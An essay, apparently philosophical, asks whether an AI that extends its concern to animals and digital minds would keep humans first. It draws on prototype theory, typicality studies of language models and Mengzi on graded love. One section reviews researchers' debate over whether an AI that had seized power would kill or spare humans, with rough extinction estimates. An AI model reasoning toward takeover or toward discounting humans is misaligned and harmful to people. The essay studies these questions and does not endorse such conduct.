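# Would AI that cares about many kinds of mind still put humans first? Paradigm cases and special obligations

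## The argument that widened concern keeps its first objects first

Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, learn most of what they know from human writing, much of which is about how people matter to one another. Developers then train the models further, partly to make them considerate towards users. Some researchers expect this work to lead to AI systems far more capable than any person. How such a system would treat humans depends in part on what it cares about and whether that changes when the system reflects on it.

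Most people care first about their families, but many also come to care about strangers, and some about animals. Philosophers call the set of beings whose interests someone counts that person's moral circle, and often picture it as rings from close to distant. An AI could similarly widen its circle to include animals, digital minds (minds that run on computers, if any exist) and beings nobody has made yet. Humans would then be one group among many, and possibly a small one. But people who give to famine relief usually still put their own families first. This is a partial precedent for AI, since humans might keep first place in its concern for a similar reason.

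"Care" and "concern" here mean a stable tendency to give weight to someone's interests when deciding what to do. The argument does not depend on whether an AI also feels anything.

### The premises

The hopeful view comes out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that learns from human writing acquires some concern for others, and acquires it mostly from cases about humans.
2. When the AI reflects, it extends that concern to other minds.
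3. Extension keeps the first objects of concern first, as people who give to strangers still feed their own children first.
4. So humans keep a protected place.

Some evidence supports Premise 1, though it concerns behaviour, not motives. Human writers tend to start from humans when they discuss who matters. In *The stakes of AI moral status*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls humans "the paradigm example" of moral patients, meaning beings that matter in themselves, before he turns to animals. A model that learns from such texts encounters the human case first and most often. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) compared language models with people on dilemmas about whom to save. The models showed a markedly stronger preference for humans, consistently choosing one human over many animals. The paper tentatively suggests that the models were weighing cognitive capacity, not species as such. If so,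 the result is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI that ranks minds this way would stop putting humans first once it encountered beings with greater cognitive capacity.

Premise 2 needs two definitions. Reflection is examining and revising one's values to make them consistent, better informed and better justified. Extension is applying a concept or concern to cases beyond those one learned it from. Reflection often leads to extension because of the demand for consistency. If a person's pain counts, it is hard to say why a pig's should not. Some people welcome extension for humanity's own sake. In the newsletter post *Moral patienthood*, Frontier Animals argues that a general moral instinct to care for all sentient beings would make AIs much more likely to care about humans, even once AIs are far more capable than humans.

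An AI's reasons for accepting premise 2 can undermine premise 3. Suppose someone admits pigs to her moral circle because equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them and however they are related to her. She has accepted impartiality, and strict impartiality puts no one first. If she instead admits pigs out of sympathy, because they remind her of the people and pets she already loves, she hasn't accepted impartiality, and her family's position is safe for now. So it matters why an AI widens its concern, and premise 2 doesn't specify the reason.

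The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 3 alone. Giving humans priority could mean giving each human more weight, reserving a share of resources for them, or prohibiting harm to them, and these protect people to very different degrees. A family that comes first in someone's affections can still go hungry if she gives everything she has to a very large number of strangers.

### How little kindness would be enough

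The argument belongs to an older dispute about whether a powerful AI would retain even a little kindness toward humans. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humans would destroy them, because it would have other uses for the energy in the sun and the biosphere and because humans left alone might build a rival superintelligence. He grants that horses survived after they stopped being economically useful because some people like them. But he thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts under reflection, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Soares should estimate how much an AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano guesses that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources,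 mostly by not having to slow its industrial expansion for perhaps a month to keep the Earth livable. A tiny preference for human survival would outweigh a gain that small.

Christiano expects such a preference because humans have it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He calls an agent kind to the degree that it would spend resources on helping weak agents get what they want, and puts humanity's kindness well above one part in a million. Humans are the only example so far of a mind at this level, so he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind. An obvious objection is that every species finds its own quirks natural, and a species fond of art would wrongly expect its machines to like art. Christiano answers that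 any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether that AI will be kind, so humans did not pick the question to suit themselves. He adds that developers select AIs for pleasing people and train them to imitate people, which seems at least as good a way to produce kindness as whatever evolution did. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50 percent.

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky think this misses the point, because an AI with a mild wish to preserve humans might want to edit them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to how a mature humanity would treat nature. It would edit out the parasites that eat animals alive, because people have other wishes besides conserving nature. Ryan Greenblatt's view is somewhere between the two camps.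 In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates a chance of perhaps 85 percent that an AI which had seized power would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or from trade with others who care. He gives about a 20 percent chance that this motivation would not be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or rival AIs are racing one another. Including deaths from the takeover itself, he estimates roughly a 25 percent chance of human extinction given a takeover. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and a reader who accepted his framework put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. These estimates are informed guesses that nobody can yet check.

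The disputants mostly have in mind an AI that cares about something unrelated and has a little kindness left over. The AI in premises 1 to 3 instead cares about a great many beings, which makes the arithmetic of tiny weights less reassuring. An AI that wants, say, to fill space with computers for their own sake gives up almost nothing by leaving humans a trillionth of its resources. For an AI that wants to help every mind that exists or could exist, the same trillionth might support an enormous number of other minds, so leaving it to humans would mean helping fewer. Soares made a related point to Christiano when he wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could go towards a future for them that he valued more. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that decides all life forms count nearly equally as "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes,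 the most numerous animals. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but premises 1 and 2 hold in it and humans end up with almost nothing.

So a tiny weight on humans could be enough, provided the AI does not treat that weight as transferable to whoever would benefit most. The argument relies on Premise 3 for this condition, and there are two quite different reasons to believe the premise.

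### Paradigm cases and special obligations

One reason is that minds organise concepts around paradigm cases, the cases from which someone first learned a concept or a concern, as most people learn what love is from their families. People then extend the concept to new cases that resemble the old ones. A child who learned "bird" from robins and sparrows later learns that penguins are birds too, but robins remain the obvious examples. If an AI's concept of a being that matters works like this, then a pig or a digital mind counts because it is like a human in some way, and humans remain the clearest case however many other beings the concept comes to include.

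The argument is a claim about psychology. If it is right, an AI will tend to keep humans central, but that gives the AI no reason to do so. The argument also needs a further step, because a clearer example of a category doesn't necessarily matter more. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, but that doesn't mean robins deserve more food. Being a clearer example can justify priority when the AI is unsure about other minds. If it is certain that humans can suffer and only half convinced that nematodes can, it has grounds to put humans ahead, though those grounds weaken as its knowledge of other minds improves.

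The other reason is that agents can have special obligations, which are duties to particular individuals because of a relationship, a role, a promise or a past benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts these with the natural duties that people have to all persons simply because they are persons. Special obligations are usually illustrated with friends, relatives, colleagues and fellow citizens. If humans stand in a relationship of this sort to an AI, it could have a reason to put them first, however many other beings it discovered who matter just as much in themselves. Similarly, a parent who learns that other people's children are as precious as her own still has to feed her own.

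Special obligation overlaps with partiality but differs from it. Partiality is giving some individuals more weight or care because of one's relation to them. Someone can be partial to a friend out of affection, with no duty involved, or can have a duty to repay a man she dislikes and would never otherwise favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), most people live in ways that show considerable partiality toward relatives and friends, and Lange (2022), in a survey of the philosophical literature, treats partiality as something that intuitively seems both obvious and justified. Philosophers have long argued about whether that intuition is right. Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are overall, have trouble accounting for duties that only one particular person has to another, and an AI whose reflection led it to consequentialism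 might conclude that it had no such duties. Even people who accept special obligations find some of them hard to explain. Diane Jeske, in *Families, Friends, and Special Obligations* (1998), notes that nobody chooses to be her mother's daughter, which makes it puzzling that the fact should create duties. Duties are less puzzling in relationships that are more like promises.

Either reason can hold without the other. Suppose a girl learns what dogs are like, and how to be gentle with them, from Rex, the spaniel next door. For the rest of her life, he is the dog she pictures when anyone says the word. As an adult she adopts a nervous, silent greyhound that hardly seems like a dog to her. Rex is her paradigm case, but she never had a duty to feed him because he was the neighbours' dog. She must feed the greyhound every day, however untypical it is. If a flood left her with one tin of dog food,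 she should give it to the greyhound, even though Rex is closer to her idea of a dog.

It follows that humans could be to an AI what Rex was to the girl, the beings from whom it learned what it is to matter, and still have no claim to the tin. They could also be like the greyhound, since an AI might come to think of other minds as much better examples of what it values and still recognise duties to the people who made it or to whom it has made commitments. The two reasons for putting humans first would also cover different people. If humans come first as paradigm cases, the priority covers all humans, including those born centuries from now. If they come first because of a relationship, it covers particular people, perhaps only the AI's developers and users, and someone would have to explain why it extends to the rest of humanity.

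The family example in premise 3 blurs this distinction, because family members are usually both the first people we care about and the people we are closest to. But people mostly learn love from their parents, and have their own children decades later, after they have come to care about siblings, friends and many strangers. If parents feed their children first, it is not because they cared about their children first. The example is therefore good evidence that close relationships keep their priority when concern widens, but rather weak evidence that the earliest objects of concern do.

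### Family or strangers

The comparison also leaves open who counts as the family. The natural reading is that humans do, since they built the AI and its first lessons about who matters were about them. Christiano leans this way when he says there are many plausible ways for a mind to care a little about a civilisation that created it. But the premise mentions only children, who are just one part of a family. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Rafizadeh recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would value humans as a mother values a much less capable child. That would put humans in the position the premise describes. As the AI's makers, though, humans look more like its parents, and what grown children owe their parents is a different and more contested matter. Many people with food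 for one would feed their child before their mother, and many mothers would insist on it. If the AI goes on to make minds of its own, the comparison could put humans behind them.

On another reading, humans are the strangers. A person's family members are close to her and like her, and the nearest thing an AI has to a family may be other AIs, including copies of itself. Its concern for humanity might then resemble a person's concern for the distant poor, added through training and argument. Premise 3 would still be true, but it would imply that AIs come first and humans are treated as strangers.

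People show strangers some concern. They mostly refrain from killing them and donate small sums to them, but they rarely give up anything their own children need. Christiano's evidence is nearly all of this kind, since it concerns how people treat weak creatures with whom they happen to share a world. His claim about tiny weights is therefore compatible with either reading. But a tiny weight would not put humans first, and it would protect them only while sparing them required little sacrifice.

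The right choice between the readings may also differ for the two supports. Paradigm cases depend on what the AI learned from, and since that was human writing, humans are on the family side almost by default. Special obligations depend on who made whom, who has benefited whom, and what either side has promised, not on the order of learning. Jeske's puzzle about ties that nobody chose applies to an AI's obligations at least as much as to a daughter's.

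## How categories grow from central cases, and when the central case changes

An AI that learned about minds from human writing would have humans as its paradigm case of a being that matters. But humans might not remain its prototype, the member of the category it judges most typical. A person's paradigm case and prototype can become different within one lifetime. Many people first learned the word "phone" from a corded phone on a hall table, and few of them would now give that as the best example of a phone, though it still is one. Similarly, humans could lose their place at the centre of the category of beings that matter while remaining members of it.

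### What makes a member typical

Much older thinking about categories held that anything with the defining features was a member, and that every member was as good an example as any other. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people do not treat everyday categories this way. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, furniture and weapons. A 1 meant the item was a very good example of the student's idea of the category, and a 7 meant it fitted very poorly or did not belong at all. The students' ratings were very consistent. When Rosch split the students randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For nine of the ten categories, 95 percent of the students gave the top-rated item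 a 1.

Typicality, or how good an example of its category something is, also affects how people think. *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) reviews experiments in which people judged as quickly as they could whether statements like "a robin is a bird" were true. They always said "true" faster for more typical members, and the difference was far larger for ten-year-olds than for adults. When asked to list a category's members, people tend to start with the typical ones. They are also unsure whether borderline cases belong to a category. In *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), thirty students judged category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed with one another about bookends and often changed their own answers about them between sessions.

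Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word covers need not all share a feature. Their features may instead overlap like those of family members, so that one has features A and B, the next has B and C, and the next has C and D. Rosch and Mervis gave 400 students the names of objects from six categories of 20 objects each, with a minute and a half to list each object's attributes. They scored each attribute from 1 to 20 by the number of objects in the category that had it. An object's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores, so an object scored highly if many other members shared its attributes.

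These scores followed the typicality ratings closely, with correlations between .84 for vegetables and .94 for weapons. Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category, but the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. In a second experiment, another 400 students named three categories to which each object belonged. The more typical an object was of furniture, for example, the more strongly the students associated it with furniture rather than with other categories. So typical members share the most with their own category and the least with others.

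On this account, a thing's typicality depends on what else is in the category. If the other minds were people, dogs and pigs, having a body would make a mind much more typical, since nearly all of them would have one. If most minds ran on computers, having a body would add almost nothing to a mind's typicality, and humans would become less typical even though they hadn't changed.

The account also gives no special role to whatever someone learned first. Rosch cites evidence that young children learn that good examples belong to a category before they learn that poor ones do. Early examples may become the typical ones, or typical examples may be easier to learn. Rosch and Mervis's experiments with invented categories of letter strings support the second explanation. The researchers controlled the learners' experience of the items, and learners found the strings that shared the most letters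 with other members easier to learn and judged them more typical. The first case learned may also have some lasting advantage, but these results can be explained without one.

Colours, basic shapes and facial expressions of emotion are exceptions. Rosch and Mervis thought that their best examples probably stand out for physiological reasons before anyone forms the category. Pure red is the best red because of how human vision works, and presumably it would remain so for someone who mostly saw orange-reds. If an AI's concern for humans worked like red, new cases could not move its centre, but if it worked like furniture, its centre would depend on its members.

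Rosch's principles concern the categories that a culture has at a given time. She did not offer them as a theory of how a child learns or of what goes on in an adult's head. She called talk of "the prototype" "a convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments of how prototypical something is. Her theory describes the pattern that human categories fall into. It does not settle whether an artificial mind would fall into the same pattern, but there is now some evidence on that question.

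### "Mother" and its extensions

The linguist George Lakoff was among those who built a theory of meaning on Rosch's work (Evans and Green, 2006). One of his main examples, in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), is the word "mother". Lakoff argues that no single definition covers its uses and that people rely on several models at once. Depending on the model, a mother is the woman who gives birth to a child, the one who supplies the egg, the one who raises the child, the father's wife, or the child's closest female ancestor. In the central case, one woman fits all of these models.

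Other kinds of mother depart from the central case. A stepmother is married to the father but neither bore the child nor supplied the egg. An adoptive mother raises a child whom another woman bore. A birth mother gives birth and then places the child for adoption. No rule produces these extensions, so speakers have to learn which ones their culture recognises. Both a foster mother and a nanny may look after a child for pay, but English speakers count only the foster mother as a kind of mother.

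Lakoff also points out that people disagree about who a "real" mother is when the models fit different women. One adopted woman says she never met her real mother, meaning the woman who bore her, while another says her real mother is the woman who raised her. Both would describe the same central case of a mother, but they disagree about which part of it makes someone a real mother.

The concept of a being that matters may have a similar structure. A typical adult human can suffer, reason and use language, and has preferences, a body and parents. A pig can suffer but cannot talk, and a digital mind might talk and have preferences without having a body. As long as no other kind of being combines all of these features, humans have a good claim to be the central case. But an AI that reflects on its values would probably ask which of the features matters, much as the two adopted women might argue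 about motherhood. If it settles on having preferences, humans no longer gain an advantage from having the other features too, and some digital minds might have more preferences, or stronger ones, than any person.

### What happens to the centre over time

Linguists who study how words change meaning have taken up Rosch's ideas, and their work is the most directly relevant to whether a category's first cases stay central as it grows. Geeraerts (1989), in *Prospects and problems of prototype theory*, describes how a category can take in members that only partly match the existing ones. A feature that was incidental among the old members can then become the one that qualifies the new member. For example, we call a brave man a lion only because he is brave, although bravery is not what makes an animal a lion.

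An AI could extend its concern in this way. Humans never had to talk to matter, since babies cannot. But suppose an AI includes digital minds because they can explain what they want. That ability is then a qualification, at least for them, and the AI might compare the next candidate with digital minds rather than with humans. After several such steps, the newest members could have nothing in common with humans, where the concern began, as in Wittgenstein's chain of overlapping features.

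De Pascale's *Core expansion in diachronic prototype semantics* traces a basic hypothesis of the field to Geeraerts's book *Diachronic Prototype Semantics* (1997). The hypothesis is that when the range of things a word covers changes, it may do so by growing around the word's core cases. On that picture, a word picks up new uses at the edge while the core stays where it was. This is the closest thing in linguistics to the claim that when concern widens, its original objects still come first, but the hypothesis is only that change *may* happen this way.

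De Pascale proposes to test it on nine English words that Dutch speakers borrowed in the twentieth century. Loanwords suit the test because they usually arrive with one simple meaning, so a researcher can follow them from the start through an archive of Dutch newspapers. The method represents each occurrence of a word as a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. Core uses are those that are most frequent in a given period and occur in the most similar surroundings, so a use that is central in one decade's newspapers can be marginal in another's. De Pascale expects that a word will usually move to a major new meaning only after its original core meaning has expanded. If that is right, growth around a core does not guarantee that the core will last, since such growth often comes before a shift.

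In *How different is prototype change?*, Winters and Nathan examine how a word's central meaning can become peripheral or disappear while a related meaning takes its place. Using examples from the sounds, vocabulary and grammar of languages, they ask whether a change at the centre is a special kind of change. They conclude that its outcomes are different, but that it happens through the same processes that modify meanings elsewhere in a category. If they are right, language has no mechanism that specifically protects central meanings, and whether one survives depends on the circumstances of each word.

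Some English words keep their central case as they gain new meanings, and others do not. "Mother" meant a female parent in Old English, and that is still its central meaning. Speakers have since extended it to the head of a convent, a person's native language, countries that founded colonies, and the main circuit board of a computer.

The central case of "bird" has changed. In Old English the word meant a young bird, and the general word was the ancestor of "fowl". Speakers gradually applied "bird" to adults as well, and adults became the central case, while "fowl" narrowed until it mostly meant chickens and similar poultry. "Dog" appears late in Old English, apparently as the name of a powerful kind of dog, when the ordinary word for the species was the ancestor of "hound". "Dog" is now the general word, and "hound" means a dog for hunting. "Arrive" came into English from French and goes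 back to the Latin for "to the shore". It first meant landing from the sea. People now also use it for trains reaching cities hundreds of miles inland, and hardly anyone who uses the word knows its connection to the shore.

Speakers kept the original members in all three cases. A nestling is still a bird, the powerful dogs are still dogs, and a ship that reaches harbour still arrives. These histories suggest a less dramatic risk from widened concern than an AI deciding that humans don't matter. Humans could still count, but the AI might not have them in mind when it makes general decisions, just as people don't have nestlings in mind when they make decisions about birds in general.

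"Mother" may have kept its central case while "bird" did not because of how each generation learns the words, though four words are too few to settle this. Nearly every child learns "mother" from a woman who is raising children, even though the word also appears in "mother superior" and "motherboard". Children in the Middle Ages could learn "bird" from adults who were pointing at grown birds. If this explanation is right, a central case lasts as long as new learners keep starting from it. Today's AI systems start mostly from human writing about humans. Their successors may learn from text that AI systems wrote, possibly about one another, so their starting point could be different.

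A single long-lived mind would not have successive generations of learners, but its central cases could still change. Rosch expected that a system of categories that came to fit the world badly would tend to change until it fitted again. When people switched to mobile phones, their central case of a phone changed within a few years.

### Would humans stay typical if most minds were digital?

Resemblance to other members is only part of what makes something typical of a category. *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories*, a 1985 paper by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, compared three sources of typicality: how much a thing resembles the other members, how close it comes to an ideal that the category serves, and how often people meet it as a member. In ordinary categories such as fruit, all three helped to predict people's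 ratings of typicality. Other categories form around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, where the ideal food would have no calories and so differs from the average one. In these categories, closeness to an ideal and frequency still helped to predict the ratings, but resemblance to other members did not.

Resemblance to other members is the worst of the three for humans. If most minds were digital and broadly similar to one another, the average mind would be close to them. Humans could stay central only if digital minds differed so much that they had no common type, or if humans stood in the middle of a wider range. The second possibility is more realistic than it may sound, because humans share language and abstract reasoning with the digital minds that people imagine, and bodies, pain and childhood with animals. A category that included all three might therefore have humans at its centre.

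Whether closeness to an ideal favours humans depends on the ideal. Humans may do well if a mind is a better example the more vulnerable it is, or the more its life can go badly. If the ideal is rich experience or high intelligence, engineers could presumably build minds that come closer to it than people do. This is some reason for concern, because the language models that preferred humans to animals in dilemmas about whom to save may have been weighing cognitive capacity, not species. Humans would fare better if the ideal were itself a kind of human, as in Oliver Habryka's suggestion that an idealised human could serve as the reference point. The ideal may well be the most important of the three sources, because "beings that matter" seems less like the category "fruit" than like a category people form around a goal, in this case deciding whom to help and whom not to hurt.

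How often people meet a thing affects how typical it seems less than they tend to expect. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* notes that its writer sees both rugs and tables every day, yet tables are much more typical furniture. Barsalou counted how often people meet a thing specifically as a member of the category. A person who passes a hundred rugs a day without thinking of them as furniture does not become more likely to see rugs as typical furniture. Likewise, an AI that exchanged millions of messages with other AI systems, but treated them all as tools, would not be meeting them as minds that matter. Once it accepted that some of them were such minds, it could soon have met far more digital examples than human ones.

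A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the centre moves. Put minds on a single scale with humans at 0 and digital minds at 1. Suppose that an AI's care for a mind falls with that mind's distance from the centre of the category, according to the formula

care = exp(−2 × distance from the centre).

Here exp is the exponential function, so care is 1 at the centre and shrinks smoothly with distance. The idea that care weakens with distance is much older than this formula, and the Confucian doctrine of graded love is a well-known example. The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has measured such a curve for an AI, and the number 2 is arbitrary.

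| Where the centre lies | Position of the centre | Care for a human | Care for a digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at humans | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Average of one human and one digital mind | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average of one human and nine digital minds | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

With the centre fixed at humans, the AI cares roughly seven times as much about a human as about a digital mind. If it recomputes the centre as the average of one human and nine digital minds, it cares roughly five times as much about a digital mind as about a human. The formula, the humans and the AI's tendency to care most about what is central are the same in both cases. An observer who saw this AI only while digital minds were rare could not tell whether its centre was fixed or recomputed.

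Adding animals changes the result. Suppose animals sit at −1, on the opposite side of humans from digital minds. With nine animals and nine digital minds for each human, the average is 0 and humans are at the centre again, this time without anyone fixing it there. But the centre depends on the balance between the two sides. If there are ninety digital minds for each human instead of nine, the centre moves to 0.81 and care for a human drops to 0.20.

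Even the fixed centre protects humans only in a limited sense, by putting a human ahead of any one digital mind. If the AI adds up its care across individuals, nine digital minds at 0.14 each count for slightly more than one human at 1, so if it could help either the nine or the one, it would help the nine. With this formula, digital minds together count for more than humans once there are more than about seven and a half of them for each human.

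### From typical to first

A clearer example need not matter more, but the formula assumes that an AI cares more about a mind the closer it is to the centre. Rosch separated typicality from preference in her instructions, which told the students that how good an example a thing is "has nothing to do with how well you like the thing". Someone might prefer to own a Pekinese and still agree that a retriever is a better example of a dog.

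A poor example of a category can still be a full member of it. Rosch notes that English speakers will say that a penguin is technically a bird, but not that a robin is, because a robin is a bird without any qualification. But a penguin is still fully a bird, and a hospital for birds would have no reason to turn one away. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found similar differences in typicality in categories with sharp boundaries. People rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, but agreed, when asked directly, that a number is either odd or not. Differences in typicality therefore appear even where every member belongs equally, so they cannot show by themselves that some members belong less, let alone that they matter less.

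Lakoff's example of mothers shows that how typical someone is of a category can differ from what we owe them. An adoptive mother is a less typical mother than one who also gave birth to her child, but it would be strange to infer that her children love her less or owe her less than other children do their mothers. An adopted son may picture someone quite unlike his own mother when he hears the word "mother" and still leave work at once when she falls ill.

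So the argument from paradigm cases needs another premise linking typicality to care. One candidate is uncertainty about other kinds of mind, which would support putting humans first only until the AI resolved its doubts. McCloskey and Glucksberg's results partly fit this idea, since people wavered about borderline members of a category but not about central ones. However, they were judging what belongs in the category rather than which members matter more.

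Central cases might also affect planning, because people who make something for a category usually have its typical members in mind. Someone who puts up a nest box "for birds" makes a hole that suits a tit or a sparrow without thinking of penguins, though she doesn't value penguins less. An AI that planned "for everyone" with humans as its default example might likewise build a world with breathable air and food that grows in soil, without ever having decided that humans come first. This would benefit humans even if the AI gave them no extra weight. The advantage would disappear, with no change in the AI's principles, if its default example became a digital mind, which needs electricity and cooling but not air. A careful planner would also notice whom it had left out and correct for it.

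The most direct candidate is that agents care more about things that resemble what they first cared about. The formula in effect assumes this. It may be true of people, and may become true of AI systems that learn from them. But experiments on categories like furniture and fruit provide no evidence for it, because it is a claim about concern.

### Typicality in language models

All of this assumes that an AI's concepts have central and peripheral members. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 40 openly available language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used ratings collected in the 1970s by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

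A language model represents each word internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The researchers first used a computer to group the items by their embeddings alone and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at the layer where each did best, so they had learned roughly which things go together. The researchers then measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category's name. If models share the human sense of typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is.

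Shani and colleagues mostly did not find this. BERT, a small model from 2018, did comparatively well, with a correlation of 0.38 between the closeness of its embeddings and the human ratings. For most models of the kind used in chatbots, the correlation was below 0.15. The layers that were best at sorting items into categories were even worse at ranking the items within them. They conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but little of their internal structure.

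Taken at face value, this undermines the hope that humans would stay central to an AI's concern because they were its first example. If an AI's concept of a being that matters had a boundary but hardly any centre, the AI would treat a human and a digital mind as two members of the same class, and nothing in the concept would put humans first.

The finding has limits, though, because similarity to a category's name is only one form in which a model might store a sense of typicality. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the study left out the most capable commercial systems, such as GPT-5 and Claude. Studies of models' behavior, rather than their representations of words, have had mixed results. Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Rayz (2021) found a modest match between human typicality and the probabilities that earlier models assigned to sentences placing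 an item in a category. When Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman (2023) asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings, its answers resembled those of human participants.

These results are compatible. A model can learn the fact that people call robins typical birds, while its own concept of a bird has little such ranking from typical to atypical. If so, an AI that readily describes humans as the clearest example of a being that matters might only be reporting a human opinion, and its decisions could give that opinion no weight.

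The categories in these studies are also far from moral ones. Shani and colleagues' 34 categories are everyday classes such as birds, fruit and furniture. To test the argument about humans directly, researchers would need to measure how typical a model considers a person, a pig or another AI to be of beings that matter, and whether the ranking changes as the model meets more digital minds. The rescue dilemmas come closer to the moral question, but they measured whom a model would save, not whom it considers typical.

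## Confucians and Mohists on extending love beyond the family

More than two thousand years ago, Chinese philosophers argued about whether care should weaken with distance. Followers of Confucius defended graded love, which begins in the family. Their rivals, the Mohists, held that people should care about everyone's welfare without distinguishing between themselves, their associates and strangers. Both schools wanted concern to reach far beyond the household, but they disagreed about what priority the family should then have.

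The best-known exchanges are in the *Mengzi*, named after the Confucian philosopher Mengzi (Mencius in Latin), who lived from roughly 380 to 300 BCE. In *Mencius*, a translation for students, Eno (2016) warns that Mengzi's followers compiled the book and often put their cause ahead of accuracy. The book therefore presents his opponents only as his followers remembered them.

### The king and the ox

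In passage 1A7, King Xuan of Qi, one of the large states then fighting for control of China, asks how earlier rulers won supremacy. Mengzi instead tells him that a true king rules by protecting his people, and that King Xuan is capable of this. As evidence, he repeats a story he heard from a courtier. The king once saw a man leading an ox to slaughter so that its blood could be used to consecrate a new bell. He told his men to spare it because he could not bear to see it whimper like an innocent man going to execution. When they asked whether to cancel the ceremony, he told them to use a sheep instead.

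The king's subjects thought he was stingy for sacrificing a sheep in place of the ox. Mengzi asks him why, if the killing of an innocent creature troubled him, killing a sheep was any better than killing an ox. The king laughs and admits that he can't explain it. Mengzi explains that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. He finds no harm in this, but he compares the king to a man who can lift half a ton and claims he can't lift a feather. Just as that man isn't using his strength, a king whose kindness reaches an ox but not his own subjects isn't using his kindness. Mengzi advises him to treat his own elders as elders should be treated, then extend this to other people's elders, and to do the same for the young.

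The king extends a kindness he already has by applying the same heart to people he has been neglecting. Mengzi does not ask him to do any less for his own parents. The extension also takes little from the royal family, because the policies Mengzi goes on to recommend mostly help other families look after their own. Households should have enough land, livestock, and mulberry trees for silk, and the king should not take farmers from their fields in the growing season, so that sons can feed their fathers better.

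James Legge's nineteenth-century translation, in the Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang I*, brings this out more strongly. In it, the king should honour his own elders "so that the elders in the families of others shall be similarly treated", which suggests that he spreads kindness partly by example. People would then still love their own families most, and the king's concern for strangers would support that gradation.

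Two details don't fit the picture of care spreading outward from the family. The king's kindness had reached an ox before it reached his subjects, so Mengzi was urging him to bring it closer to home. The king also understood the ox's suffering by comparing the ox to an innocent man on his way to execution, yet his human subjects were still going hungry. Humans might likewise gain little from being an AI's paradigm case.

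The role of seeing is another difficulty. If concern depends on what someone sees, an AI that dealt mostly with other AI systems might spare them and sacrifice humans instead, without any ill will towards humans.

Mengzi does not say in 1A7 that strangers should receive less than kin. He is more explicit in 7A45, where he distinguishes affection for kin, humaneness towards people in general, and a sparing care for other creatures. These are different attitudes, so the gradation is more than a single feeling that fades with distance.

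### What the king would be doing

Scholars disagree about what it means to extend kindness, and their answers bear on whether family would still come first. According to *Extending Kindness* (Brys 2023), most interpreters take kindness to be an emotion and think that extending it means feeling it towards more people or in more situations. They disagree about whether the king comes to do so by reasoning.

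David Wong thinks that extending compassion involves reasoning. On his account, the king reflects on the likeness between an innocent man, a frightened ox and a suffering people, and relives what he felt until his compassion extends to his subjects. Others, including P. J. Ivanhoe, deny that extension is reasoning. Myeong-Seok Kim emphasises that the king saw the ox as facing a death it didn't deserve, and needs to see his people as suffering hardship they don't deserve.

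Suppose Mengzi is asking the king to be consistent. Then the king's reason for sparing the ox was equally a reason for sparing the sheep, and a reason to feed his own hungry father is equally a reason to feed someone else's. This leads towards impartiality, which removes the gradation between love for family and love for others. Family keeps its priority only if a man's being *my* father counts as a relevant difference. The king would then grant that every son should put his own father first, which is more or less what Mengzi's policies allow.

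If extension instead means cultivating a feeling, love will probably remain graded in practice, because a feeling that comes easily at home is likely to be weaker where it takes effort. But this is only a tendency. King Xuan felt more for an ox than for his subjects, and someone who spent years learning to see strangers' hardship clearly might come to feel it as keenly as her brother's.

Brys concludes that kindness is a capacity for intelligently performing kind actions, not an emotion, and that to extend it is to exercise it. Mengzi tells the king that if he extends his kindness he will be protecting his people, but a ruler can feel for his people and still fail to help them, as King Hui of Liang did when he moved people and grain around during famines and thought that this was enough. Mengzi also treats kindness as making the king able to protect his people, as eyesight makes a man able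 to see a cartload of firewood, and an emotion does not give anyone an ability. Brys allows that kind actions can fail, so a king who opens the granaries is acting kindly even if a disaster destroys his kingdom before the famine ends.

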